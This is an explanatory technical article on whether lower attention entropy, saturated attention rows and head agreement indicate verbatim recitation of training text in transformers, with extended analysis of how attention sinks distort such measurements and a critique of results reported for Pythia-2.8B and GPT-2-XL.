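# Attention concentration and entropy as signs of verbatim recitation in language models

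## What attention entropy measures and why recitation might lower it

A language model recites when it generates a passage of its training text word for word. Most of what a model produces does not appear verbatim in that text, but some of it does. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, cite work in which commercial models reproduced much of the first Harry Potter book after a prompt of a few words from its opening chapter. Recitation matters for privacy and copyright, and it also raises the question of whether the computation inside a model looks different when it recites than when it produces new text.

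Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. One proposed sign of recitation is that attention narrows onto a few words, which researchers usually express as a drop in entropy, a measure of spread. If this happens, someone with access to the model's internals could perhaps detect recitation as it occurs. Whether the drop is real, and whether recitation causes it, depends a good deal on how researchers define and average these quantities.

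### Tokens, attention rows and the test for recitation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Greedy decoding always adds the most probable token to the text and then repeats the process, so each prompt has only one continuation.

The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the textbook account of how a head works. The head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with each position's key, then divides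 by the square root of the vectors' dimension to get a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so the head at position i distributes its weight over i positions, including its own. Those i weights form an attention row. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200 heads and therefore produces 1,200 rows for every token it processes.

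The usual test for recitation uses only the model's output, not its internal workings. A training sequence is k-extractable if the model, prompted with k tokens of it (the prefix), reproduces the next k tokens (the suffix) exactly under greedy decoding. Whether a sequence counts as memorized therefore depends on the length k and the decoding rule. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, use k = 16, 32 and 50. In OpenWebText, the corpus they take as GPT-2-XL's training data, they found 5,590 extractable sequences at k = 16 and 4,800 at k = 50.

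The test can miss memorized text, because a single wrong token in a suffix of fifty puts a sequence among the non-memorized ones, even if the model has stored nearly all of it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also note that sampling or longer prompts may bring out text that greedy decoding misses. A model can also pass without having stored the sequence, for example by continuing a list of consecutive whole numbers by rule. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out by training small transformers on random strings of 100 bits, which have no rule to find. They also use a different criterion, counting a string as memorized once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, given the true bits before each one.

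### Entropy, effective positions and saturation

Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the weights in one attention row. The attention entropy of the row is

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + aₙ ln aₙ),

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. H is zero when one position holds all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when the n weights are equal. The exponential of H is easier to picture. It gives an effective number of positions: a row with entropy H is as spread out as a uniform row over exp(H) positions.

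In the row (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the large weight contributes 0.14 nats and the small ones 0.15 each, so H is about 0.59 nats, or 1.8 effective positions. A uniform row over the same four tokens has 1.39 nats and 4 effective positions. Most of the concentrated row's entropy comes from its small weights, which matters for long rows with a tail of hundreds of them.

A cruder measure is the maximum weight in the row, and a cruder one still is saturation, which records only whether the maximum passes a threshold. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro count rows whose maximum exceeds 0.95. Entropy and saturation usually agree, but they need not:

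| Attention row | Maximum weight | H (nats) | Effective positions | Saturated at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal weights | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 | No |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.8 | No |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.4 | No |
| 0.96, with 0.04 spread evenly over 1,000 others | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.6 | Yes |

The only saturated row in the table has higher entropy than the row (0.90, 0.10) because it has a long tail. One set of texts can therefore produce both more saturated rows and a higher mean entropy than another.

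A longer row also needs a larger gap in scores to saturate. If one position's score exceeds the scores of n − 1 others, all equal, by g, its weight passes 0.95 when g is greater than ln(19(n − 1)), which is about 4.0 for a row of 4 positions and 6.4 for a row of 32. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* shows that dividing by the square root of the dimension keeps the scores of random vectors at a variance of 1. A gap of 6.4 is therefore far larger than random vectors would produce, so a saturated row of ordinary length reflects something the model learned in training, though not necessarily anything about the input text.

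H is also hard to interpret because studies report it as a mean over positions, texts and heads. A mean of 1.39 nats could come from every row being uniform over 4 positions, or from half the rows putting all their weight on one position while the other half are uniform over 16. If recitation changed only a handful of heads, averaging over a thousand heads could easily hide the change.

Attention entropy also differs from two other kinds of entropy. Output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and it is low when the model is confident about the next token, for whatever reason. *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces "knowledge entropy", which describes how widely the feed-forward layers spread their activity over their internal units. A sentence such as "entropy falls on memorized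 text" could refer to any of the three.

### Entropy and divergence from uniform attention

Some studies report the distance of attention from uniformity instead of its entropy. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, do so in a method for detecting membership, that is, whether a text was in the training data at all. For each row they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the row and the uniform distribution over all T tokens of the text. They read larger values as sharper attention. With the sums running over positions, and a weight of zero contributing nothing,

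KL = Σ a ln(a ÷ (1/T)) = Σ a ln a + ln T = ln T − H.

The middle step uses only the fact that the weights sum to 1. For texts of equal length, high divergence and low entropy are therefore the same finding, so reporting both adds no further evidence.

The equivalence between entropy and divergence fails for texts of unequal length. A head that always puts its whole weight on the preceding token has H = 0 for any text, but its divergence is ln T, which is 3.47 nats for 32 tokens and 4.16 for 64. The longer text scores higher even though the head does the same thing in both. Length affects entropy in the opposite direction, since a head that attends diffusely gains entropy, and so looks less concentrated, as the number of available positions grows. Neither measure is safe unless the compared texts have the same length.

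The zero point of the divergence is misleading too. In a left-to-right model, a head at position i can attend to only i positions, so its entropy is at most ln i. A head that always attends as evenly as it can therefore has an average entropy of (ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln T)/T over the text. For T = 32 this is 2.55 nats, which is about 0.92 below ln 32. A head with no preference among the available tokens thus scores 0.92 nats of apparent concentration. This comes from the early rows. The row at position 1, for example, has a single weight, which must equal 1, so its divergence is 3.47. The minimum average divergence rises slowly with length, to 0.97 at 128 tokens, and approaches 1.

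When both groups of texts have the same T, they have the same floor, which cancels when one group's divergence is subtracted from the other's. The floor still affects ratios and percentage changes. It also affects how to interpret a single value, since a divergence of 1.2 is only 0.28 above the floor of 0.92. Comparing each row with the uniform distribution over its own i positions would remove the floor.

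### The case for sharper attention

A saturated head outputs nearly a single value vector, while a diffuse head outputs a blend of many. This is why sharp attention might be expected during recitation. Recitation must reproduce every token exactly, and many passages in a training corpus share most of their wording. For example, the first lines of two software licences may differ only by a name. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the name passes on a clear signal of which licence it is, whereas a head that averages evenly over 32 positions gives the name a weight of about 0.03.

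Zaree and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to a sequence during training may leave the model with a distinctive and more concentrated pattern of attention for that sequence, while unfamiliar text draws a more diffuse one. This argument is looser than the one about copying, because they do not explain why familiarity should produce concentration rather than some other regularity.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro make a stronger theoretical claim. They describe multi-head attention as an associative memory (a store that returns an item when given a cue for it) whose capacity grows with the number of heads, and they say this capacity arises from softmax saturation. The two theoretical papers they cite do not support the claim as it stands, though it is a natural reading. The claim matters here because, if true, it would make low entropy part of the mechanism of recitation rather than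 just a plausible accompaniment to it.

"Associative memory" has several senses. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats the attention layer as a short-term memory of the current context and the feed-forward layer as the persistent, long-term one. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) instead treats the trained weights of both as memories. The distinction matters for recitation because an attention row can only point to positions in the prompt and in the text generated so far. The next token of a memorized suffix is generally not there to copy, so it has to come from the trained weights. A saturated head could still contribute by copying the value vector of a single cue, which the head's learned output matrix would then convert into support for the stored next token.

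The proofs themselves use saturation differently, to keep earlier examples fitted while new ones are added. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, consider a single attention layer that must produce the right label for each of a set of examples. They show that m heads can fit arbitrary labels to at least m(r − 1) + 1 examples, where r is the smaller of the context length and the head dimension, provided that the input vectors meet certain linear independence conditions. (A footnote distinguishes this notion of memorization from associative memory.) The proof adds heads one at a time and makes each new head responsible for r − 1 new examples. The new head's weights are the sum of two terms. The first is free to be tuned to the new examples. The second gives scores of zero on the new examples and distinct scores on the earlier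 ones, and it is multiplied by a constant large enough to saturate the softmax on the earlier examples. The head's output on those examples then no longer depends on the first term, so tuning that term cannot disturb what the earlier heads have fitted.

In this construction, a head saturates on the examples it is not responsible for memorizing, which keeps it from interfering with them. By the same algebra, an input from outside the training set would generally saturate the head too, because only the head's own examples cancel the large term. If transformers worked this way, saturation would not be a sign of memorization, and a memorized example might even show slightly less of it than a new one.

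Mahdavi and colleagues also trained such layers on synthetic data with a context of 32 and 100 possible labels. Four heads could fit about 550 examples perfectly, and eight heads about 1,300. With a saturation threshold of 0.99, many heads were saturated on most examples, but nearly every example had at least one unsaturated head, which agrees with the proof. The experiment shows that saturation is common in a layer that has memorized its data, but it does not compare memorized examples with unmemorized ones.

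The other paper, *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024), makes almost no use of saturation. In its task, which is closer to language, one attention layer must give the correct next token for each of a set of token sequences. With m heads of dimension d_h and token vectors of dimension d, Dana and colleagues prove a capacity of at least m × d_h + d associations, without a limit on context length. For 16 heads of dimension 64 and d = 1,024, that is 2,048 associations, against 1,009 from the formula of Mahdavi and colleagues. The proof solves a system of linear equations in the heads' outputs, which must be linearly independent across sequences. This independence does not require sharp rows. Dana and colleagues push only one head to saturation, making it attend to the current token on every input. That head stands in for the connection that carries the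 current token's vector past the attention heads.

Their experiments offer slightly more support for the idea that attention patterns matter. In trained models, capacity grew with the square of the head dimension, faster than the proof requires, and Dana and colleagues suspect that wider heads benefit from being able to express more attention patterns. However, more expressive patterns are not necessarily sharper, and each row in these experiments covered only two tokens. The two papers establish that attention heads can store associations and that more heads can store more of them. The link from storage to saturation is Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's own hypothesis, and it needs measurements to support it.

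### The case for ordinary attention

Recitation may not need unusual attention. Kim and colleagues adopt a widely held view from earlier work that the feed-forward layers act as a memory of keys and values. The first weight matrix compares the incoming vector with a set of learned keys. The resulting coefficients determine how much each row of the second matrix, called a "memory vector", contributes to the output. If the words of a memorized passage are stored in these matrices, attention only has to supply a vector that distinguishes this passage from others.

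A diffuse head can identify a prefix by averaging over all of it, because different prefixes generally have different averages. Mahdavi and colleagues prove a version of this. In one proposition they set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes every score equal and so gives attention the highest possible entropy. As long as the examples' averages are sufficiently distinct, this uniform layer mixes in enough context for a second attention layer to memorize the examples. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from experiments, including one that exchanges weights between models. In their small transformers, the heads convey which sequence the model is reading, and the feed-forward layers store its contents.

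Where models store facts is still unsettled. Dana and colleagues suppose that feed-forward layers hold the facts in large models, but when they compared models with equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only model memorized more. They attribute this to the slower training of feed-forward layers, which had not reached their potential by the time the attention-only model finished training.

But where a model stores a passage would not determine its attention entropy during recitation. The feed-forward layers could store the passage under a key that depends on one rare name, in which case a head that attends sharply to that name would help retrieve it. The attention weights could also hold associations that many diffuse heads retrieve together. Neither low nor unchanged entropy during recitation would therefore prove whether attention stores the text.

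### Three questions that need separate evidence

Studies often merge three questions: whether attention is sharper on average during recitation, whether it goes to particular tokens, and whether either difference is specific to recitation.

Mean entropy, divergence from uniform attention and saturation counts measure how sharp attention is on average, but not where the weight goes, because rearranging the weights in a row leaves each measure unchanged. For example, a row with 0.9 on the first token has the same entropy as a row with the same weights rearranged to put 0.9 on a rare surname. During recitation, a head could therefore shift its attention onto a trigger token, meaning a token in the prefix whose replacement makes the model lose the memorized continuation, without any change in entropy. Entropy also falls when a head puts extra weight on an attention sink, a position (usually the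 first) that draws much attention whatever its content, but this drop gives no information about the passage. Researchers have to look at the positions themselves to learn where attention goes, then change the tokens there and check whether the model still recites the passage to learn whether it depends on them.

Specificity is the hardest of the three to establish because recited text also differs from other text in many other ways. It is often repetitive or formulaic, and the model predicts it with confidence. Attention may sharpen on any text of that kind. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They tracked OLMo, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, through pretraining on 2,000 instances from the first training batch, which were not selected for recitation. In the one-billion-parameter version, attention entropy and output entropy both fell steadily.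 Sharper attention and greater confidence can therefore develop together throughout training, and a link between low attention entropy and recitation might only reflect this.

Whether a measured difference can be attributed to recitation depends on the comparison texts. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compare memorized sequences with sequences from the same corpus whose greedy continuation fails to match the original. They call this set matched, meaning equal in number, and leave a comparison with equally predictable non-memorized text to future work. Zaree and colleagues compare texts in the training data (members) with texts outside it (non-members), but a model may not be able to recite a member. A difference specific to recitation would have to persist against a matched control, meaning non-memorized text with the same length, format, repetition and predictability as the memorized text.

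## How attention sinks distort entropy measurements

In most language models, many heads put the largest weight in almost every attention row on an attention sink, usually the first token of the text. That token is often uninformative, such as the word "The" or a marker that starts every input. Because the sink's weight is so large, a small change in it changes the entropy of the whole row. Entropy can therefore fall on memorized text because the sink has grown stronger, even if the heads divide the remaining weight among the other tokens in the same proportions.

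### The discovery of sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while working on a memory problem. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent ones would limit this growth. They tested this with Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the position mattered much more than which tokens filled it.

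The attention weights explain the collapse. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token, on average over 256 short sentences. Deleting that token removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which changes every other weight in the row. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models generally use several initial tokens as sinks. That fits their results for Llama-2-7B, where keeping four initial tokens instead of one lowered perplexity from 11.88 to 9.59, but in Pythia-12B one token was enough (11.95, against 12.09 with four).

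*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern back to work from 2019 that called it "null attention" or a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

Gu, Pang and colleagues introduced the usual measure of how common sinks are in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). They average the weight that a head's rows give to the first token and count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. The sink metric is the percentage of heads with a sink. On natural text it was 77% for GPT-2-XL and 99% for Llama-3-8B. They also found sinks throughout the Pythia family, even in a version with 14 million parameters. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared attention entropy on memorized and other text in GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B, which both belong to families with sinks.

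### Why sinks form

Softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to the head. Xiao and colleagues argue that the surplus weight tends to go to the first token because every later position can attend to it. This weight adds little to the head's output if the first token's value vector is short, since the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found lengths near zero in several models, and setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduced performance.

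Two training experiments by Gu and colleagues test this account more directly. In the first, the researchers gave small models an extra key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key in nearly three quarters of the heads, and the models predicted text as well as before. In the second, they replaced softmax with a function that scores each position independently, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the sink metric fell from 45% to about 2%, and the models predicted text only slightly worse. The sum-to-one constraint is evidently a large part of the cause of attention sinks.

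*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows that a single head can alternate between doing useful work and attending to a sink. The experiment trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial language. After three designated characters, the model had to repeat the character before them, and after any other character, it had to follow a fixed table of probabilities. The head learned to attend to the preceding position at the designated characters and to the start token everywhere else, where the feed-forward layer made the prediction. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. In the paper's theory of why sinks become so extreme, a small value vector at the start token lets the head put weight there with little effect on its output, and heavy weight in turn leads training to shrink the vector further.

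Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in Gemma 7B, a Google model. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the start token otherwise. They also propose that such idle heads help the model as a whole by slowing the blending of token representations. Attention blends these representations at each layer, and over many layers this can make them too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma's representations without the start token. If their explanation is right, larger models should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start token rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

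The explanations can both be true, because a constraint can produce surplus attention weight and leaving that weight unused can also be beneficial. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists further explanations based on the model's internal mechanisms, such as circuits built on a few extreme activations.

### The sink's share of a row's entropy

Let s be the weight on the sink. The other positions share the remaining 1 − s. Dividing each of their weights by 1 − s gives new weights b that sum to 1, and the entropy of these is the sink-removed entropy, H_r. Each original weight outside the sink is then (1 − s)b, so

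H = −s ln s − Σ (1 − s)b ln((1 − s)b)

= −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s)H_r

= h(s) + (1 − s)H_r.

The second line follows from splitting the logarithm of the product and from the b's summing to 1. The term h(s) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities s and 1 − s. It is zero when s is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 nats when s is 0.5.

The two terms behave very differently in a row with a strong sink. The table is for a row of 32 positions, one of which is the sink.

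| Row | s | Effective number of other positions | h(s) | (1 − s)H_r | H (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 31 positions weighted equally | 0.90 | 31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Same, with a stronger sink | 0.95 | 31 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Other positions twice as concentrated | 0.90 | 15.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| All weight outside the sink on one token | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the entropy by 0.30 nats, even though the other 31 tokens keep the same weights relative to one another. Halving the effective number of other positions, a real narrowing of attention within the passage, cuts it by only 0.07 nats, about the same as raising s from 0.90 to 0.912. The effect is small because H_r is multiplied by 1 − s, so when the sink holds 90% of the weight, H changes by only a tenth of any change in H_r.

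The last row of the table shows the opposite error, in which a sink hides concentration rather than imitating it. The head in that row puts half of its weight on a single informative token, a clear sign of retrieval, yet its entropy is almost twice that of the idle head with s = 0.95. If recitation switched heads from the sink to a rare name in the prefix, mean entropy could rise, and researchers might wrongly conclude that attention had become more diffuse.

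Fu and colleagues derive a matching split for the head's output. If the sink's value vector is zero, the output equals (1 − s) times the average of the other value vectors, weighted by b. The sink's weight then scales the output, while H_r measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the other tokens, and H combines both effects.

Small shifts in sink weight would be enough to produce the entropy gaps that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured, which are 0.13 nats per head in Pythia-2.8B and 0.02 in GPT-2-XL. In a row of 32 attention weights where the sink's weight is between 0.5 and 0.9 and the others are equal, raising the sink's weight by two to four percentage points would produce the larger gap, and raising it by less than one point would produce the smaller.

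Research outside the study of memorization already treats low entropy as a sign of attention sinks. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) links irregular attention entropy to poorer performance in models that encode a long context in separate pieces. Giving all the pieces a shared prefix to serve as the sink lowered the entropy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses near-zero entropy to detect sinks, including those away from the first position. Low H on memorized text could also be a sign of sinks.

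### Saturation counts and agreement between heads

A sink alone can account for every row in Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's count of saturated rows, because the 0.95 threshold applies to a row's largest weight, whichever token receives it. Suppose a head's rows put 0.94 of their weight on the first token in one set of texts and 0.96 in another. The count would include none of the rows from the first set and all of the rows from the second, though the head behaves almost identically in both.

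Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's measure of agreement between heads has a similar weakness. It counts how often rows from different heads have their largest weight at the same position, and they take higher agreement to mean that heads are converging on the same evidence. But idle heads also agree, because their largest weight is on the sink. If 15 heads in a layer of 25 have their largest weight on the first token, they form 105 agreeing pairs. If 20 do, they form 190, so increasing the number of such heads by a third increases the number of these pairs by 81%. The researchers plot agreement only among heads that pass the saturation threshold, which could make the sink even more prominent.

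If one stronger sink could produce lower entropy, more saturated rows and more agreement, these are not three independent findings. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compute all three on full attention rows, including the first position. Counting how many saturated rows concentrate on each position would show how much of the result is due to the sink.

### What makes a sink stronger or weaker

A sink biases the comparison only if its strength differs between the memorized texts and the others. A start-of-text token can cause such a difference, depending on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with this token always in first place. The sink metric was 91% when the token was present at test time. Without it, the metric fell to 0.05% and the models' predictions became very poor. A model trained without a fixed start token formed its sink on whatever token came first,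 and the metric stayed at 65% with or without the start token at test time.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it examined, the first position triggers the extreme activations that accompany sinks, whatever token occupies it. Mistral-7B is an exception. According to *House of Cards* (2024), its extreme activations appear at the first full stop, or at the start token if one comes before it. If the start token comes after the full stop, they appear at both.

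Line breaks and punctuation can become sinks in other models too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that full stops and newlines become sinks in much the same way as first tokens, because heads in the early layers make these tokens attend mainly to themselves. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that attention in Llama-2-70B concentrated on the first word of a copyright notice and on a digit 2 from its year. Additional sinks change the entropy considerably. If the 0.90 in the first row of the table were split evenly between two sinks, H would rise by about 0.62 nats, even though the head would still be mostly idle.

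Repetition can weaken or eliminate an attention sink. When Gu and colleagues fed models a single repeated token, the sink metric fell to zero in Mistral and Llama models. These models have no separate vector for each position, so identical tokens receive identical representations. Every copy then acts as a sink as strongly as the first, and attention spreads across them. In GPT-2-XL, which does have position vectors, the metric fell only from 77% to 62%. Pythia encodes position in the same way as Llama, so highly repetitive memorized text could affect its attention differently from GPT-2-XL's.

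The sink metric also tends to fall as texts get longer, which is another reason to compare texts of equal length. The context length used in training has the opposite effect. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on contexts of 128 tokens and many in models trained on longer ones. This affects comparisons between models, but not between two sets of texts given to the same model.

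Memorized sets often contain code and boilerplate, with many line breaks, delimiters and repeated phrases, so they could differ from ordinary prose on several of these points at once. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text in the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found that the kind of text had a negligible effect on their sink metric. This is some evidence that such differences matter little. But the metric only counts heads above 0.3, so a head that averages 0.90 on prose and 0.95 on code counts the same both times. Such a count can also miss differences like the one reported in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, where a head in Llama-2-7B is active on GitHub code and idle on Wikipedia text. Settling the question requires measuring s directly on memorized and comparison texts, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not report such a measurement.

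### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks do more than absorb surplus weight, which complicates removing them from the entropy calculation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". In its theoretical construction, all tokens after a separator attend to that separator, whose value vector adds the same tag to each of them. A later layer uses the tag to average over exactly those tokens. The first layer's attention rows look like those of an idle head, but the later averaging depends on them.

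Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of attention sink in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, so the heads added almost nothing. The other, found mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which can broadcast information across the image. Attention weights alone could not distinguish the two. The proportions may differ in language models, because the heads in these vision models attend in both directions.

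*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, October 2025) describes an experiment that links attention sinks to recall in language models. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. In free recall, the model saw a list of 64 nouns and had to output all of them in any order. In the running span task, it had to output only the last one to seven. The researchers then disrupted attention in the layers with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token, using dropout, which sets part of a layer's activity to zero.

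Free recall declined most at the first item, but also across the rest of the list. Disrupting attention at other positions harmed recall only locally. The running span task showed no significant loss. In another task, closer to reciting a passage from its prefix, the models had to continue a stretch of 64 symbols that they had just seen. When the stretch could come from anywhere in the list, the same disruption significantly harmed both GPT-2 models but not Llama, whose free recall had also barely changed.

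The experiment tested recall of lists in the prompt, whereas recitation draws on text stored in the weights. The damage also does not prove that the sink held information about the list. Fesser and colleagues found that taking attention away from a sink can be disruptive even when its value vector is close to zero, presumably because the head then attends to tokens it would otherwise have ignored. In either case, the heads that attend to the sink contributed to successful recall. A difference in s between memorized and other text could therefore be part of recitation, and a correction that removes s would remove that difference too.

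### Corrections and their costs

Reporting the sink weight s and the entropy of the remaining attention H_r separately loses the least information. A rise in s with H_r unchanged would mean that heads were less active on memorized text, while a fall in H_r would mean that they concentrated their non-sink attention on fewer tokens. When s is 0.99, H_r describes only the remaining 1% of the weight, yet a plain mean counts that row as heavily as one from an active head. Weighting each row's H_r by 1 − s avoids this problem, but the weighted mean can change just because different heads have become active, so it is safer to compare the same head on both sets of texts.

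A simpler correction drops the sink, rescales the remaining weights and reports H_r alone. This gives the same result for a head with s = 0.99 as for one with s = 0.10 if both spread the rest of their weight identically. It also requires locating every sink. Suppose a row of 32 positions puts 0.60 on the first token, 0.30 on a full stop that is a second sink, and 0.10 evenly on the others. Dropping only the first token gives H_r = 1.41 nats. If the full stop gains 0.05 at the expense of the others, H_r falls to 0.80 because the second sink still distorts the measurement.

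Dropping some attention weights and rescaling the rest removes a sink only if the sink is among the weights dropped. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to study the training of reasoning models, computes it in several ways to check robustness. One version keeps only the largest weights in each row and another keeps only the first 256 positions, and both rescale what is left. A sink on the first token would normally remain in both versions.

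Researchers can also weight each position by the length of its value vector, so that attention counts only as far as it can affect the output. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses similar reasoning to identify inactive heads by more than their average weight on the first token. Weighting by length keeps sinks that broadcast information and discounts those that do nothing, and the sinks don't have to be listed in advance. But the measure still depends on s. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the corrected entropy is 2.50 nats for the first row of the table and 1.83 for the second, which widens the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.67. The gap largely disappears only when the sink's value vector is very close to zero. Length also ignores direction, so two long value vectors that cancel each other would count as two large contributions.

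The last option is to begin every text with the same token. This removes differences due to the first token's identity, but the attention weight it receives still depends on the later tokens. The token should match how the model was trained, because Barbero and colleagues' models performed badly when the expected start token was missing. Adding a token also changes the prompt, so a sequence that was k-extractable without it may no longer be. The extraction test and the attention measurements therefore have to use the same input.

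## Attention entropy on memorized and other text in Pythia and GPT-2-XL

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off some attention heads to stop models from reciting memorized text. To explain why this worked, they compared attention on memorized and other text. Attention entropy was slightly lower on memorized text in both models they measured. After they removed heads, this gap shrank in one model and reversed in the other.

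### The memorized texts and the comparison texts

The study used GPT-2-XL and two models from the Pythia family, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models together with their training data, the Pile, so anyone can check a model's output against that data.

For each Pythia model, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro took 20,000 memorized sequences from a public list that Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compiled for *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. The list comes from a test at k = 32, in which Biderman and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32. For GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro ran the extraction test on OpenWebText themselves and found between 4,800 and 5,590 memorized sequences, depending on k. For comparison, they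 drew an equal number of non-memorized sequences from the same corpus.

The two sets differ in more than memorization. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined the same public list in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. Most of the memorized sequences had at least six copies in the training data, including web page boilerplate, software licences, religious texts and stock passages of HTML and JavaScript. Others followed a template, such as a repeated phrase or a series of rising numbers. Sequences that were neither copied this often nor templated made up only 11% of what the largest Pythia model had memorized, and 4% for the smallest. Low-perplexity sequences were also far more likely to be memorized. A random draw of non-memorized text would contain much less of this material, so the comparison is also between formulaic, predictable text and ordinary text.

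Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report exactly 20,000 memorized sequences per Pythia model at k = 16, 32 and 50, but they do not explain how they obtained the sets for 16 and 50. The public list from Biderman and colleagues does not directly supply either set. A model that recites a sequence after 32 tokens may fail to do so after 16. The test at k = 50 needs 100 tokens, but Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 of each sequence.

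### Differences before pruning

Three of the study's four measures describe attention: mean entropy, the number of saturated rows (those with a maximum weight above 0.95), and how often different heads put their largest weight on the same position. The fourth, the top-two logit margin, describes the output. It is the difference between the raw scores of the model's two most probable next tokens, and its exponential is the ratio of their probabilities.

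Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro took these measurements in Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2-XL. They left out the larger Pythia model because it needed too much compute. The table gives their results for the complete models.

| Model | Text | Mean entropy per head | Saturated rows per head | Top-two logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Memorized | 2.08 | 22,400 | 8.79 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Other | 2.21 | 15,990 | 2.01 |
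| GPT-2-XL | Memorized | 1.27 | 33,845 | 7.68 |
| GPT-2-XL | Other | 1.30 | 19,185 | 2.02 |

Mean entropy was lower on memorized text than on other text, by 0.1325 (about 6%) in Pythia and by 0.0222 (less than 2%) in GPT-2-XL. Saturated rows were more common on memorized text, by a factor of 1.40 in Pythia and 1.76 in GPT-2-XL. Pythia had the larger difference in entropy but the smaller relative difference in saturated rows, which suggests that the two measures partly reflect different changes in attention.

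The study reports entropy only as totals and averages over heads, so its results don't show whether attention was slightly sharper on memorized text in most heads or much sharper in a few. In GPT-2-XL, the entropy gap adds up to 26.7 over 1,200 heads. The total would be about the same if 27 heads each had one unit less entropy on memorized text and the rest did not change.

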